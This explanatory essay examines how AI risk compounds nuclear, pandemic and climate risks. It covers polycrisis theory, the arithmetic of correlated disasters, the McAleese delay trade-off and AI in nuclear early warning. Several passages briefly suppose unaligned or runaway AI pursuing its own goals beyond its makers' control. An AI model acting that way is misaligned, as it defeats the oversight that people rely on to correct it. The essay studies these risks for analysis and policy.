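# How AI risk interacts with nuclear, biological and climate risks

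## What a joint catastrophe is

A joint catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that arises when two or more large dangers affect each other in ways that make them more likely or more harmful than they would be separately. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to one if, for example, an error in an AI system reached national leaders during a nuclear crisis, or a disease outbreak struck a health service that depended on AI. Researchers have considered how AI could interact in this way with nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and proposals to cool the planet artificially. The course of events that leads to such a disaster is called a joint scenario. An earthquake and an epidemic in the same month would be part of a joint scenario only if they affected each other, for example if the earthquake destroyed hospitals.

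*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of a catastrophic loss of life and well-being on a global scale. It uses the death of a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people today, as a reference point rather than a strict threshold. Other writers set much lower thresholds. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited an early book on the subject, would count ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of economic loss. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who study military uses of AI, use one million deaths across several regions within a few years. The choice matters most for weapons, since a war that killed five million people would meet only the lowest of these death tolls.

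A hazard is an event or process that can cause harm, such as an outbreak or a missile launch. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the hazard do its harm. If a healthy teenager slips on an icy pavement, the ice is the hazard and the result is a bruise. A woman of eighty with brittle bones may break a hip in the same fall and, if she lives alone and can't reach a phone, lie there for hours. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that early writing on global catastrophe often treated the hazard as the whole risk and paid little attention to how the world would respond under stress. Frequent air travel, for example, is a vulnerability that lets a virus do more damage, and yearly air passengers doubled from two to four billion between 2000 and 2019.

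### How two risks interact

Two risks can affect each other in four ways.

| Interaction | An example with AI |
|---|---|
| One risk triggers the other | An AI system that analyses sensor data mistakes a harmless event for a missile attack, and leaders respond with nuclear weapons. |
| One risk makes the other worse | During a pandemic, the algorithms that select posts on social media spread false claims about a vaccine, and fewer people take it. |
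| Both have a common cause | A fault in one AI model on which hospitals and power companies both depend disables them at the same time. |
| The response to one weakens protection against the other | A government alarmed by a rival's AI programme expands its own with money and staff meant for pandemic preparedness. |

A cascade is a chain in which one failure triggers the next, often in a different system. Cascades and common causes need different remedies. A hospital with its own generator can keep running when the grid fails, but the generator doesn't help if the hospital's equipment has the same software fault as the grid's.

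*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) sorts the connections between crises in a similar way. Common stresses affect several systems at once, domino effects pass from one system to the next, and feedbacks occur when crises in two systems worsen each other. The paper doesn't list harmful responses separately, though economists know them well from the food trade. When world food prices jump, governments restrict exports to protect their own consumers, and Arnscheidt and colleagues note that these restrictions usually push prices up further.

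### Worst cases and systemic risk

Research on joint catastrophes draws on two traditions that have had surprisingly little contact. The first is the study of worst cases, meaning events that could kill a large part of humanity or all of it. Researchers in this tradition have written at length about asteroids, volcanic eruptions, nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI, but mostly one at a time. The second is the study of systemic risk, a term familiar from banking for the risk that a whole system fails and not just one of its parts. Researchers in this tradition trace how small disruptions grow through networks of trade, finance or transport. They usually have smaller disasters in mind, and apart from climate change they have written little about the hazards the first group studies.

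In the systemic tradition, *Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes how a global crisis can form step by step. Several stresses build up inside one system until its behaviour shifts. Similar shifts happen at about the same time in other, largely separate systems. The shifts then combine into a much larger crisis, which spreads quickly across the remaining boundaries between systems. The growing scale of human activity, closer connections and a loss of diversity all make this pattern more likely. The paper illustrates it with two case studies from the linked financial, energy and food crises of 2008–2009. Two cases from the same two years are little evidence of how common the pattern is, and neither crisis came close to killing a tenth of humanity.

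Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word "polycrisis" in the 1990s to describe the world's entangled problems as a whole. Lawrence and colleagues define it more narrowly, as the causal entanglement of crises in several global systems that significantly harms humanity's prospects. In their model, slow stresses weaken a system until a fast trigger pushes it out of balance, as when lightning strikes a forest that has been drying for years. In a review summarised by the German science news service idw, Huan Liu and Ortwin Renn distinguish a polycrisis, in which several crises are already unfolding and reinforcing one another, from a systemic risk, which may never become a crisis.

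Arnscheidt and colleagues, most of them at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, set out to join the two traditions. They start from hazards and vulnerabilities, as disaster researchers do, and add two ideas. Amplification is the process by which a hazard causes far more damage than its direct impact. In March 2021 one container ship ran aground in the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. A nuclear war could cool the climate and starve people in countries that no missile hit. Latent risk is dormant under present conditions but becomes active under others. For example, industry has used up most of the easily accessible fossil fuels, which might prevent a collapsed society from industrialising again.

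They illustrate how these ideas fit together by comparing the world to a ball resting in a valley. After a small shock the ball rolls back, but a large enough shock carries it over the ridge and it rolls down the far side. Vulnerability here covers how shallow the valley is, how steep the far slope is and how bad things are at the bottom. They think three trends have made the world more vulnerable: closer connections, less diversity (in food crops, for instance) and dependence on technology that no single person understands. They concede that all three also bring large benefits, and they borrow a thought experiment to explain how connections can both help and add to vulnerability. If someone ties together a hundred ladders leaning against a wall, each ladder becomes much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

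AI has a small part in this framework. Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest that developments in AI could grow into a catastrophe well before any system matches human ability in every area, and they name interactions with biological and nuclear risk as one route. They cite other work for this claim but do not test it, as their paper is conceptual and presents no new data. They also acknowledge that describing risk as a hazard that strikes with some probability works poorly when hazards trigger each other, which happens in many joint scenarios. For those cases they recommend the model of stresses and triggers, but they keep the language of risk because it lets researchers speak clearly about the worst outcomes.

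### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security agencies in the United States have long used a simpler tool. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), the product of workshops on AI and global security with more than 300 participants, applies it to AI:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat here means the actors who might do harm, with their intentions and capabilities. It is close to "hazard" but emphasizes people, and possibly machines. Vulnerability is defined above, and consequence is the resulting harm, including any that spreads beyond the first event. Because the three terms are multiplied, a large cut in any one of them reduces the overall risk. Vaccination made polio a far smaller danger without eliminating the virus. During the Cold War, hotlines between capitals made leaders less vulnerable to misreading each other. Later treaties such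 as New START, which capped American and Russian arsenals, limited how bad a war could be.

AI can change all three terms at once. It can raise the threat by giving unskilled people abilities they lacked and skilled people more reach, and some researchers expect that AI systems acting on their own could become a threat. It can add vulnerabilities as institutions come to depend on systems whose inner workings even the developers find hard to interpret. It can worsen the consequences by speeding events up, leaving officials less time to check a report or call a halt. Because the terms are multiplied together, raising each by half would more than triple the product.

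That arithmetic holds only if the terms are independent, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that they often are not. Attackers adapt, so a defence that closes one weakness may send them to another. With a powerful AI system, the terms can become impossible to separate, because poor oversight is a vulnerability that could turn the system into a threat. The Federation therefore treats the formula as a rule of thumb for sorting policy proposals by the term each would reduce. Calculating an actual probability for risks that depend on one another requires other methods.

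Scholars disagree about whether good management can keep such systems safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that accidents are normal where parts interact in unexpected ways and failures spread faster than operators can diagnose them. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" responded by pointing to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run dangerous operations with very few disasters thanks to constant vigilance, clear responsibility and learning from small failures. The Federation draws on both schools but doubts that the conditions for high reliability are easy to reproduce with AI, because many organisations share the systems, competition rewards haste, and operators grow complacent as the software improves.

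### AI as a catastrophe and AI as a risk factor

Much of the literature on AI and catastrophe describes AI itself as the disaster, with a system more capable than people pursuing its own goals and its makers unable to stop it. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such "unaligned" AI at one in ten over the coming century. He defined an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or through a collapse or tyranny from which humanity cannot recover.

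Ord also described risk factors, which raise the chance of catastrophe, or weaken the ability to respond to it, without being catastrophes themselves. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might leave most of humanity alive but push the countries involved towards nuclear or biological weapons. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) made an early case that AI is a risk factor too, even without human-level intelligence. They traced how existing and near-term AI could worsen familiar dangers. An AI arms race between two nuclear powers could become military and make a first strike more likely. False information spread by social media algorithms could undermine the public trust that quarantine and vaccination depend on, and could stall action on climate change in much the same way. Competition over AI could also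 divert attention and money from every other danger, as some observers thought COVID-19 had done to climate change and nuclear proliferation. For asteroids and volcanoes, they expected no effect beyond these general ones.

Their paper presents hypotheses, showing that the paths are plausible but not measuring how much risk each one adds. It also largely leaves out AI's benefits, so it does not show whether AI raises or lowers the total risk. Maas and colleagues went further in one field, military AI, by comparing the two roles there. They judged that swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to become a global catastrophe of their own in the near term, because they were costly, hard to produce in sufficient numbers and no match for existing weapons of mass destruction. They saw far more potential for catastrophe where military AI interacts with nuclear weapons.

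Researchers draw the boundary between the roles differently. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat a pathogen designed with the help of AI as a biological risk that AI has increased. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies the same event as a direct AI risk, because the path from the misused model to the harm is short. Chin reserves "second-order" for knock-on effects, such as political breakdown after AI causes mass unemployment. An analyst who added separate estimates of AI risk and biological risk could easily count the engineered pandemic twice.

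### The dispute over "polycrisis"

The word "polycrisis" became fashionable at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2023 and immediately drew objections. The historian Niall Ferguson called it "just history happening". *Have you heard about "the polycrisis," yet?*, an essay in the newsletter Unpopular Front, raises the suspicion that people use the word to avoid conceptual work and that it is only a fancy way to say that a lot is going on. The political scientist Daniel Drezner is slightly more sympathetic in *So you're worried about a polycrisis*. He thinks the word's proponents are trying to name something beyond ordinary history, because they believe a more connected and complex world is vulnerable in a new way.

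The term's defenders concede part of this. Several of them work at the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre whose *Polycrisis* grants that people often use the label vaguely and without a proper definition. They respond that some crises do cause others. The institute's *Earth's polycrisis is no mere illusion* points to warming of about 0.18°C per decade between 1970 and 2010, with 0.27°C per decade predicted for 2010 to 2040, and to a run of animal-borne outbreaks from SARS in 2002 to COVID-19 and after. Both trends could be worsening by coincidence, so the case depends on the further claim that warming makes outbreaks more likely. Epidemiologists can test that claim without using the term polycrisis.

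Louis Delannoy and colleagues asked fifty research experts what "polycrisis" means. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *New study ahead of Davos* (2026), the team found four different interpretations, none of which reduces the term to a buzzword. The team also warned that casual use would turn it into a cliché and that its conflicting meanings could lead to quite different decisions. *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global polycrisis* (2025) applies the idea, deriving an assessment method from two recent food and energy crises.

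Probably the most useful objection comes from the economist Noah Smith, who argued that people who warn of a polycrisis underrate the many mechanisms in the world economy that buffer shocks. Food and energy markets, for example, recovered from much of the disruption that followed the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Lawrence and colleagues included only reinforcing loops in their causal diagrams and left the dampening ones for later work. An account of how AI interacts with another danger can easily have the same gap, such as when it traces a path from a false alarm to a missile launch but leaves out the officer who doubts the alarm and makes a phone call.

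## How to calculate risks that depend on one another

Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear war and an engineered pandemic each have a 10% chance of happening over the next few decades. If the two are independent, learning that one had happened would not change a forecaster's estimate of the other. The chance of avoiding both is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, which leaves a 19% chance of at least one disaster. The chance of both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

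If the two are fully correlated, they happen together or not at all. The chance of at least one falls to 10%, while the chance of both rises to 10%. One rule covers these cases and everything in between:

P(at least one) = P(war) + P(pandemic) − P(both)

As long as two risks each stay at 10%, the chance that at least one happens and the chance that both happen add up to 20%. So if correlation raises the chance of both, it lowers the chance of at least one by the same amount.

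Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, that correlation can lower the chance that at least one disaster strikes while raising the chance that both do. Ord cares mainly about the chance of at least one, because an existential catastrophe can happen only once. For smaller disasters, the chance of both may be more worrying, since a country might recover from a pandemic or a limited nuclear war but not from both within a few years.

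Even a weak correlation changes the chance of a double disaster a good deal. If two disasters each have a 10% chance of happening and are independent, the chance of both is 1%. A correlation of 0.2, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means full correlation, would raise that to 2.8%. The chance of at least one would fall only from 19% to 17.2%.

Ord also concluded that large risks deserve more than their proportional share of attention. If a 20% risk and a 10% risk are independent, the total risk is 28%. Removing the larger cuts the total by 18 percentage points and removing the smaller cuts it by 8, so the larger is more than twice as important. If the smaller disaster happens only when the larger one does, removing the smaller doesn't reduce the total.

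All of these calculations keep the probability of each risk fixed. In a joint scenario, one disaster often makes the other more likely, so the probabilities change too. The last two rows of the table show the effect on the same pair of 10% risks.

| How the war and the pandemic are related | At least one | Both |
|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 20% | 0% |
| They are independent | 19% | 1% |
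| They are fully correlated | 10% | 10% |
| A pandemic raises the chance of war from 10% to 50% | 19% | 5% |
| A breakdown in world cooperation raises each to 15%, and they are otherwise independent | 28% | 2% |

When a pandemic makes war more likely, the chance of at least one disaster stays at 19%, because the extra wars happen only when a pandemic has already struck. The chance of both is five times higher. A shared risk factor, such as the loss of cooperation in the last row, raises both numbers. Correlation therefore lowers the chance of at least one disaster only if the separate estimates already include every way in which one disaster could cause the other.

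Ord expected "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks", according to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of anonymous reading notes that also question whether anyone can estimate such correlations reliably. The essay *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* objects that *The Precipice* still quantifies what each of several "quasi-independent" hazards contributes. The essay says a research fellowship similarly encouraged its fellows to treat AI, climate change, biosecurity and nuclear weapons as separate problems by sorting fellows into those four groups.

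### Prevention, response and resilience

Disasters reach the worst outcomes only when several defences fail, and here too the result depends on whether the failures are related. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience lets some people survive and rebuild even if it does. They write the probability that a given risk causes human extinction as

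p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then gets past response, and e is the chance that it finally gets past resilience. Halving any one of the three halves p, so they advise comparing how often each can be halved for the money available. Nobody can do much to stop a large asteroid impact from becoming a global disaster once it has happened, which makes g nearly 1. Money for asteroids should therefore go to deflection and to food supplies. For most other risks each layer gives diminishing returns, and a large enough budget should cover all three.

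The formula holds whether or not the layers are independent, because g and e are each the chance that a layer fails given that the earlier layers have failed. An analyst who tests each layer by itself and multiplies the results can get the wrong answer if the layers depend on one another. An invented example shows how large the error can be.

Suppose that each layer fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or 0.1%. Now add a common cause, such as a fault in an AI model that disease surveillance, hospitals and food distributors all use. The fault is present 10% of the time and raises each layer's failure rate to 50%. When it is absent, each layer fails about 5.6% of the time. The failure rate of a single layer is

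0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5.6% ≈ 10%

exactly as before. The rate at which all three fail is

0.1 × (50%)³ + 0.9 × (5.6%)³ ≈ 1.3%

or about thirteen times the independent figure. Someone who inspected the layers one at a time would find no difference between the two worlds.

The conditional version of the formula gives the right answer. Prevention fails 10% of the time. Once it has failed, there is an even chance that the fault is present, so response fails about 28% of the time. When both have failed, the fault is very probably present, so resilience fails about 46% of the time. Multiplying 10%, 28% and 46% gives 1.3% again.

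In this example, making the common fault rarer would reduce the risk more than making each layer more reliable in normal conditions, because almost 99% of the triple failures happen while the fault is present. Halving how often the fault occurs, without changing its effects, would cut the total from 1.27% to about 0.6%. If engineers instead halved each layer's failure rate in normal conditions, the total would only fall to 1.25%.

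Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider interactions between layers or between risks, and note that these interactions can help as well as harm. For example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic might delay research on a treatment but also hinder a terrorist. They do address one kind of common cause, advising against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer.

The paper also discusses events that weaken the layers before the main hazard arrives. The deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision on Tenerife in 1977, happened after a terrorist attack on another airport. Diverted aircraft crowded the airfield, so planes could not use the separate taxiing and take-off routes that would normally have kept them apart. On a larger scale, the paper describes a nuclear war that destroys advanced technology but leaves survivors, followed by another catastrophe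 that kills them but that a technologically advanced society could easily have avoided.

### Whether to delay advanced AI

The most disputed calculation of this kind concerns the pace of AI development. Delaying advanced AI gives researchers more time to make it safe, but it also prolongs humanity's exposure to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that a safe and very capable AI might help remove. McAleese (2022) tried to quantify this trade-off in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*

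McAleese uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as the world stays vulnerable. A step risk comes all at once with a particular event, such as the invention of a dangerous technology. McAleese treats the arrival of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, as a step risk. If it goes badly, there is an existential catastrophe, and if it goes well, the AI prevents all other existential catastrophes.

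Let a be the chance of catastrophe if such an AI arrives now, d the amount by which one more year of safety research lowers it, and h the chance that something else causes an existential catastrophe during that year. Without the delay, humanity comes through with probability 1 − a. With it, humanity must first survive the year and then the AI. The delay lowers total risk if

(1 − h) × (1 − a + d) > 1 − a

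which is the same as

h < d / (1 − a + d)

McAleese set a at 50% for an AI built in 2022 and d at one percentage point a year, in effect assuming that researchers would need about fifty years to solve the problem. With those inputs, the break-even value of h is just under 2% a year. McAleese compared d with h directly and so put the break-even value at about 1%. The fuller calculation favours delay more because surviving the extra year is worth only half as much if the AI that follows has an even chance of ending in catastrophe.

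McAleese took figures for the other dangers from *The Precipice*, which the review article *Extinction of the human species* describes as Ord's own assessment of how likely the risks are. The risks over a century were 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for all natural risks together. These add up to about 0.003% a year, about one three-hundredth of the yearly gain from research. McAleese thought that if these were the only other dangers, a delay of a thousand years would add little risk.

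The answer is less clear when the calculation includes other new technologies. Ord's estimates for the century were 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made risks and 1 in 50 for other man-made risks. McAleese combined these into about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI, and concluded that speeding up AI might reduce total risk if these other risks were growing or were larger than the risk from AI. If humanity faced AI first, it might never have to face the others.

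The 8% assumes that the three risks are independent. If they were fully correlated, it would be 3.3%. Even the higher figure comes to less than 0.1% a year when spread evenly over the century, well below either break-even point, so McAleese's own inputs favour at least a short delay. But the even spread is doubtful. If a dangerous technology were about to appear, its risk would be concentrated in a few years, and a delay that included those years would add far more risk than an even spread implies.

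McAleese defended rough guesses by arguing that the risks differ by several orders of magnitude. That argument works for asteroids, where the gap is enormous, but less well for engineered pandemics and similar risks, where the gap is only about tenfold and the assumed rate of progress in safety research could easily be wrong by that much. McAleese guessed that research would lower AI risk at a roughly steady rate, but noted that if progress slowed as the easier problems ran out, another year of delay would at some point add more risk than it removed.

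The calculation is harder because a, d and h depend on one another. War or severe climate damage might break down the cooperation needed for a careful approach to AI, which would raise a. Computing power gets cheaper during a delay, so more groups might become able to build a dangerous system, including some with no safety staff. AI far short of superintelligence can also raise h if it helps people misuse biology or makes a nuclear crisis harder to manage. Slowing the development of all AI systems would reduce that danger, but holding back only the most advanced ones would not. McAleese preferred to slow risky technologies and speed up protective ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development, but doubted that countries could coordinate well enough to do it.

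The inputs are now mainly of historical interest. McAleese wrote in August 2022, when GPT-3 was still an example of a recent AI system. Ord has since reviewed how the risks in the book had changed. He judged that the chance of a nuclear war starting had risen, and that the climate was probably less sensitive to emissions than people had feared. He distinguished between a risk that falls because people act and one that turns out to have been smaller all along. The break-even calculation needs the same distinction for AI. A year of research might raise the estimate of *a* by showing that a planned system is more dangerous than its makers believed. The research would still have been useful if they then changed their plans.

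### A model of several disasters at once

Undheim and Ahmad (2024), in *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, asked how many large disasters it would take to put humanity on a path towards extinction. They started with five stories: a technology boom that ends in collapse, a climate cataclysm, runaway AI, an escape of engineered organisms and a third world war. They turned each story into growth rates for 19 indicators, including economic output and trade, and projected them to 2075. They then combined the stories in pairs and larger groups, ending with a "monster" scenario in which everything goes wrong.

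The modelled world eventually recovered from a single disaster, in most cases within about 25 years, but not from several that struck close together around the middle of the period. The paper concludes that "two or more" disasters would be enough to start the downward path.

The assumptions largely determine that result. For single disasters, Undheim and Ahmad mostly slowed growth and let it recover on a pattern taken from the Great Depression. For combined disasters, they made growth negative and allowed only a minimal rebound before 2075, so the economy doesn't recover. An economy that shrinks by 1% a year is 22% smaller after 25 years, whereas growth of 1% a year would make it 28% larger. For the monster scenario, they also multiplied the damage by between 1.1 and 1.3.

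The number of disasters needed to cause severe effects also depends on the assumed interaction. When two disasters together simply did twice the damage of one, severe effects began only after five to seven had accumulated. The number is three to five in the abstract, for a "modest" interaction effect, and two or more in the conclusion. The first laboratory leak happens in 2047 when the biological disaster stands alone but in 2037 when it is combined with AI, so the comparison changes both the disaster's timing and whether it is combined with AI.

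Undheim and Ahmad acknowledge much of this. They describe their work as a set of if-then conditions and do not predict how likely any scenario is. They modelled economic growth and decline but not deaths, and even the monster scenario did not reach extinction. They consider their approach conservative and expect that a model with more indicators would produce worse outcomes. It might, but it could also include the repairs, substitutions and emergency measures that help economies recover from slumps, which would improve the outcomes.

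### Interaction multipliers and conditional forecasts

An interaction multiplier represents how much worse two disasters are together than they would be if neither affected the other. Analysts can apply it to damage, as Undheim and Ahmad did, or to probability. For the two 10% risks at the start of this section, the chance of both is 1% if they are independent (a multiplier of 1) and 10% if they are fully correlated (a multiplier of 10). The multiplier in this example can take any value from 0 to 10.

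Engineers who assess nuclear power stations can narrow that range because they have long records of pumps and valves failing together. Nobody has a comparable record for global catastrophes. If an analyst picks a multiplier of 3 without data, the calculated joint risk will be three times what it would be if the risks were independent. That result is not evidence, however elaborate the model, because it only reflects the analyst's choice. Assumed multipliers can still show how sensitive a conclusion is to the choice of multiplier, provided that the analyst tries several values and publishes all the results.

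Conditional forecasts would be better evidence. A researcher could ask a forecaster for the chance of nuclear war in a decade with a severe pandemic and in a decade without one. If the two answers are equal, the forecaster regards the risks as independent. The answers must also be consistent with the forecaster's overall estimate of each risk. Someone who puts both risks at 10%, and the chance of war given a pandemic at 50%, must put the chance of war without a pandemic at about 5.6%. Many people would probably give a higher number when asked directly, which would show that they had not thought through how the risks are connected.

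Ord's estimate of the existential risk from great-power war includes the war's effect on every other danger, which separate estimates for each hazard could miss. He asked readers to imagine knowing that no such war would happen in the next hundred years, and to consider how much existential risk would disappear. He guessed about a tenth. Since he put the total risk at one in six, great-power war accounts for roughly 1.7 percentage points, more than most of the individual risks in his book. The figure is one person's judgement, and Ord added that "it is impossible to be precise".

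Most well-known estimates of AI risk are less useful here because they concern AI alone. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which the median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In another study, a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, and a group of concerned participants put it at 25%. Neither set of figures shows how the danger from AI would change during a war or a pandemic. Forecasters have come closer to this by estimating how AI affects the chance of an epidemic.

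Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. Researchers can score a forecast about what would follow a severe pandemic only if one happens, and the disasters that matter most here may never happen.

### Whether to use probabilities at all

Some critics think these numbers shouldn't guide policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the two main ways to justify a probability both fail for extinction caused by AI. Forecasters can't rely on how often similar events have happened, because nothing similar enough has, and they can't work from an accepted theory the way physicists do, because there isn't one. Past technical breakthroughs and disasters may still offer qualitative lessons.

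*Dark Speculation* (2025) objects that nobody can list the possible outcomes of the most advanced AI, so there is no complete set of events to assign probabilities to. The paper recommends that groups first write detailed stories of how things might go wrong, and that analysts then assign losses and probabilities to them. Listing outcomes is even harder for joint scenarios, because ten hazards form 45 possible pairs and each pair can interact in more than one way.

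*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* favours quantifying uncertainty in general but argues that a 15% chance of doom differs in structure from the chance that a bridge will collapse. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* defends such numbers on practical grounds, arguing that "15%" communicates more than "a serious possibility", that changes in an estimate show how someone has responded to new evidence, and that a record of forecasts reveals who tends to be right. These are good reasons to ask experts for numbers but weaker reasons to multiply the numbers together, because any errors multiply too.

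Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests reporting two other quantities, Belief and Plausibility, alongside probability. Suppose someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. A natural estimate of the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, since one of the three visible sides has one. But across all six sides, there is at least one star and there could be as many as four. Lohn calls the minimum share, 1/6, the Belief in a star, and the maximum share, 4/6, its Plausibility. The gap between them represents ignorance. Once someone has seen all six sides, Belief, Plausibility and probability are equal.

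An expert's view of a catastrophe can take the same form, as three shares that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). The corresponding probability is C / (C + N). A stated probability of 25% could therefore come from an expert who claims to know everything relevant (C = 0.25, N = 0.75) or from one who has almost no evidence either way (C = 0.001, N = 0.003). Lohn points out that the sceptics and the concerned group could have had the same Belief in catastrophe (C) and disagreed only about the strength of the evidence against it.

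Nobody asked the two groups the extra questions, so Lohn can't tell whether this was so. Other evidence suggests that the concerned participants gave weight to cases in which a more intelligent species had driven a less intelligent one to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group also seemed more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. A joint scenario usually depends on such an argument, so the two groups would probably differ even more about AI combined with another danger.

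The problem of dependence also arises in Lohn's examples of combining experts' estimates. Suppose one expert is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. If the remainder in each case reflects ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each has independently found some reason to expect disaster and none against it. If the remainder reflects confidence that no catastrophe will happen, a standard method called Dempster's rule gives about 4%. An analyst who doesn't ask whether the remainder reflects ignorance could therefore be wrong by a factor of about eight.

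Both results assume that the experts worked independently. If they read the same papers, adding up their confidence counts the same evidence twice, so Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging. In one of his examples, with two experts who are each partly ignorant, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 7.8% under Dempster's rule and 5.2% under the averaging method.

Lohn claims that these methods make it clearer what people know and don't know. Officials could use them with little extra effort by asking how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He does not claim that the methods are more accurate than probability. Different rules for combining evidence give different answers, and some can produce paradoxes. Forecasters have had far more practice with probabilities, and experts may judge the strength of evidence no more reliably than they judge the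 likelihood of an event.

The simplest version of this approach is to report a range. An analyst who has good reason to put two risks at 10% each, but no evidence about how they are related, can say that the chance of both is between 0 and 10%. The reading notes on *The Precipice* describe a similar check, which is to assume that the risks are independent, then fully correlated, then fully anti-correlated, and see how the conclusions change. In the example of the three defences, if the analyst knows only that each fails 10% of the time, the chance that all three fail together could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, whereas it would be 0.1% if the failures were independent.

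Even a range this wide can help with decisions. The Federation of American Scientists advises officials to look for policies that work across several views of where AI is heading, and to ask whether better evidence would arrive in time to change course. Keeping emergency plans on paper, or giving a hospital's backup system different software from its main one, is cheap enough to be worthwhile over most of the range. Deciding whether to delay advanced AI by ten years is much harder, because the delay may be justified at one end of the range but not at the other.

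## AI in nuclear early warning and command

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warnings, make decisions and give orders about nuclear weapons. Its designers have long worried about faults that several safeguards share. The United States watches for missiles with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. Sunlight that fools a satellite should not affect a radar. AI could make both sensors more accurate, but if the same software interprets data from both, they may begin to produce the same errors.

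Early warning, meaning the sensors and analysis that detect a possible missile attack, has to work fast. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine close to the coast could arrive in less than half that time. Officers use some of those minutes to check the data and reach the right people by telephone, which might leave the president with only a few minutes.

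The deadline matters most to a country that is prepared to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. The United States and Russia both keep this option, largely because each knows where the other's missile silos are and could try to destroy them. A leader with a secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, can wait to see whether the alarm is real instead of launching on sensor data alone.

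### The alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at a command centre south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and US-Soviet relations were about as bad as they had ever been. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. Investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

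Petrov doubted the alarm because an American first strike would surely have involved more than five missiles, and the ground radars showed nothing. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. He later said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he thought a colleague might well have passed the alarm on.

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people have someone like Petrov in mind when they call for a "human in the loop". The evidence does not show that Petrov saved the world, though people sometimes credit him with it. The officers and politicians above him could also have doubted the warning of five missiles, but they would have had less time and would have started from a report that an attack was under way.

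### From sensor to order

American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or monitor the sensors for readings that suggest a fault. Sensor monitoring could be especially useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

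Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so early-warning software has to learn from test flights, space launches and simulations, and it will do best on events that resemble them. Some of the worst false alarms came from events that the operators had not expected. In 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a submarine-launched missile, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the crews never received the notice. A strict filter might have screened out the rocket, but it might also screen out a real missile on an unusual path.

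The next step is to combine data from different sensors. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, plans to develop software that would merge satellite, radar and other intelligence data into one clear picture for officers and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi points out that without such help, analysts may struggle to keep up with the growing volume of data during a crisis.

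In November 1979, a training scenario appeared on the screens of the US air defence command in Colorado as if it were a real Soviet attack. The following June, a faulty computer chip caused another false warning of incoming missiles. The sensors were working properly both times, and officers found the error by checking the sensor data, which showed no missiles. An AI system that merges the data and passes on only its conclusion would make that check harder, so officers would need a way to see what each sensor had reported.

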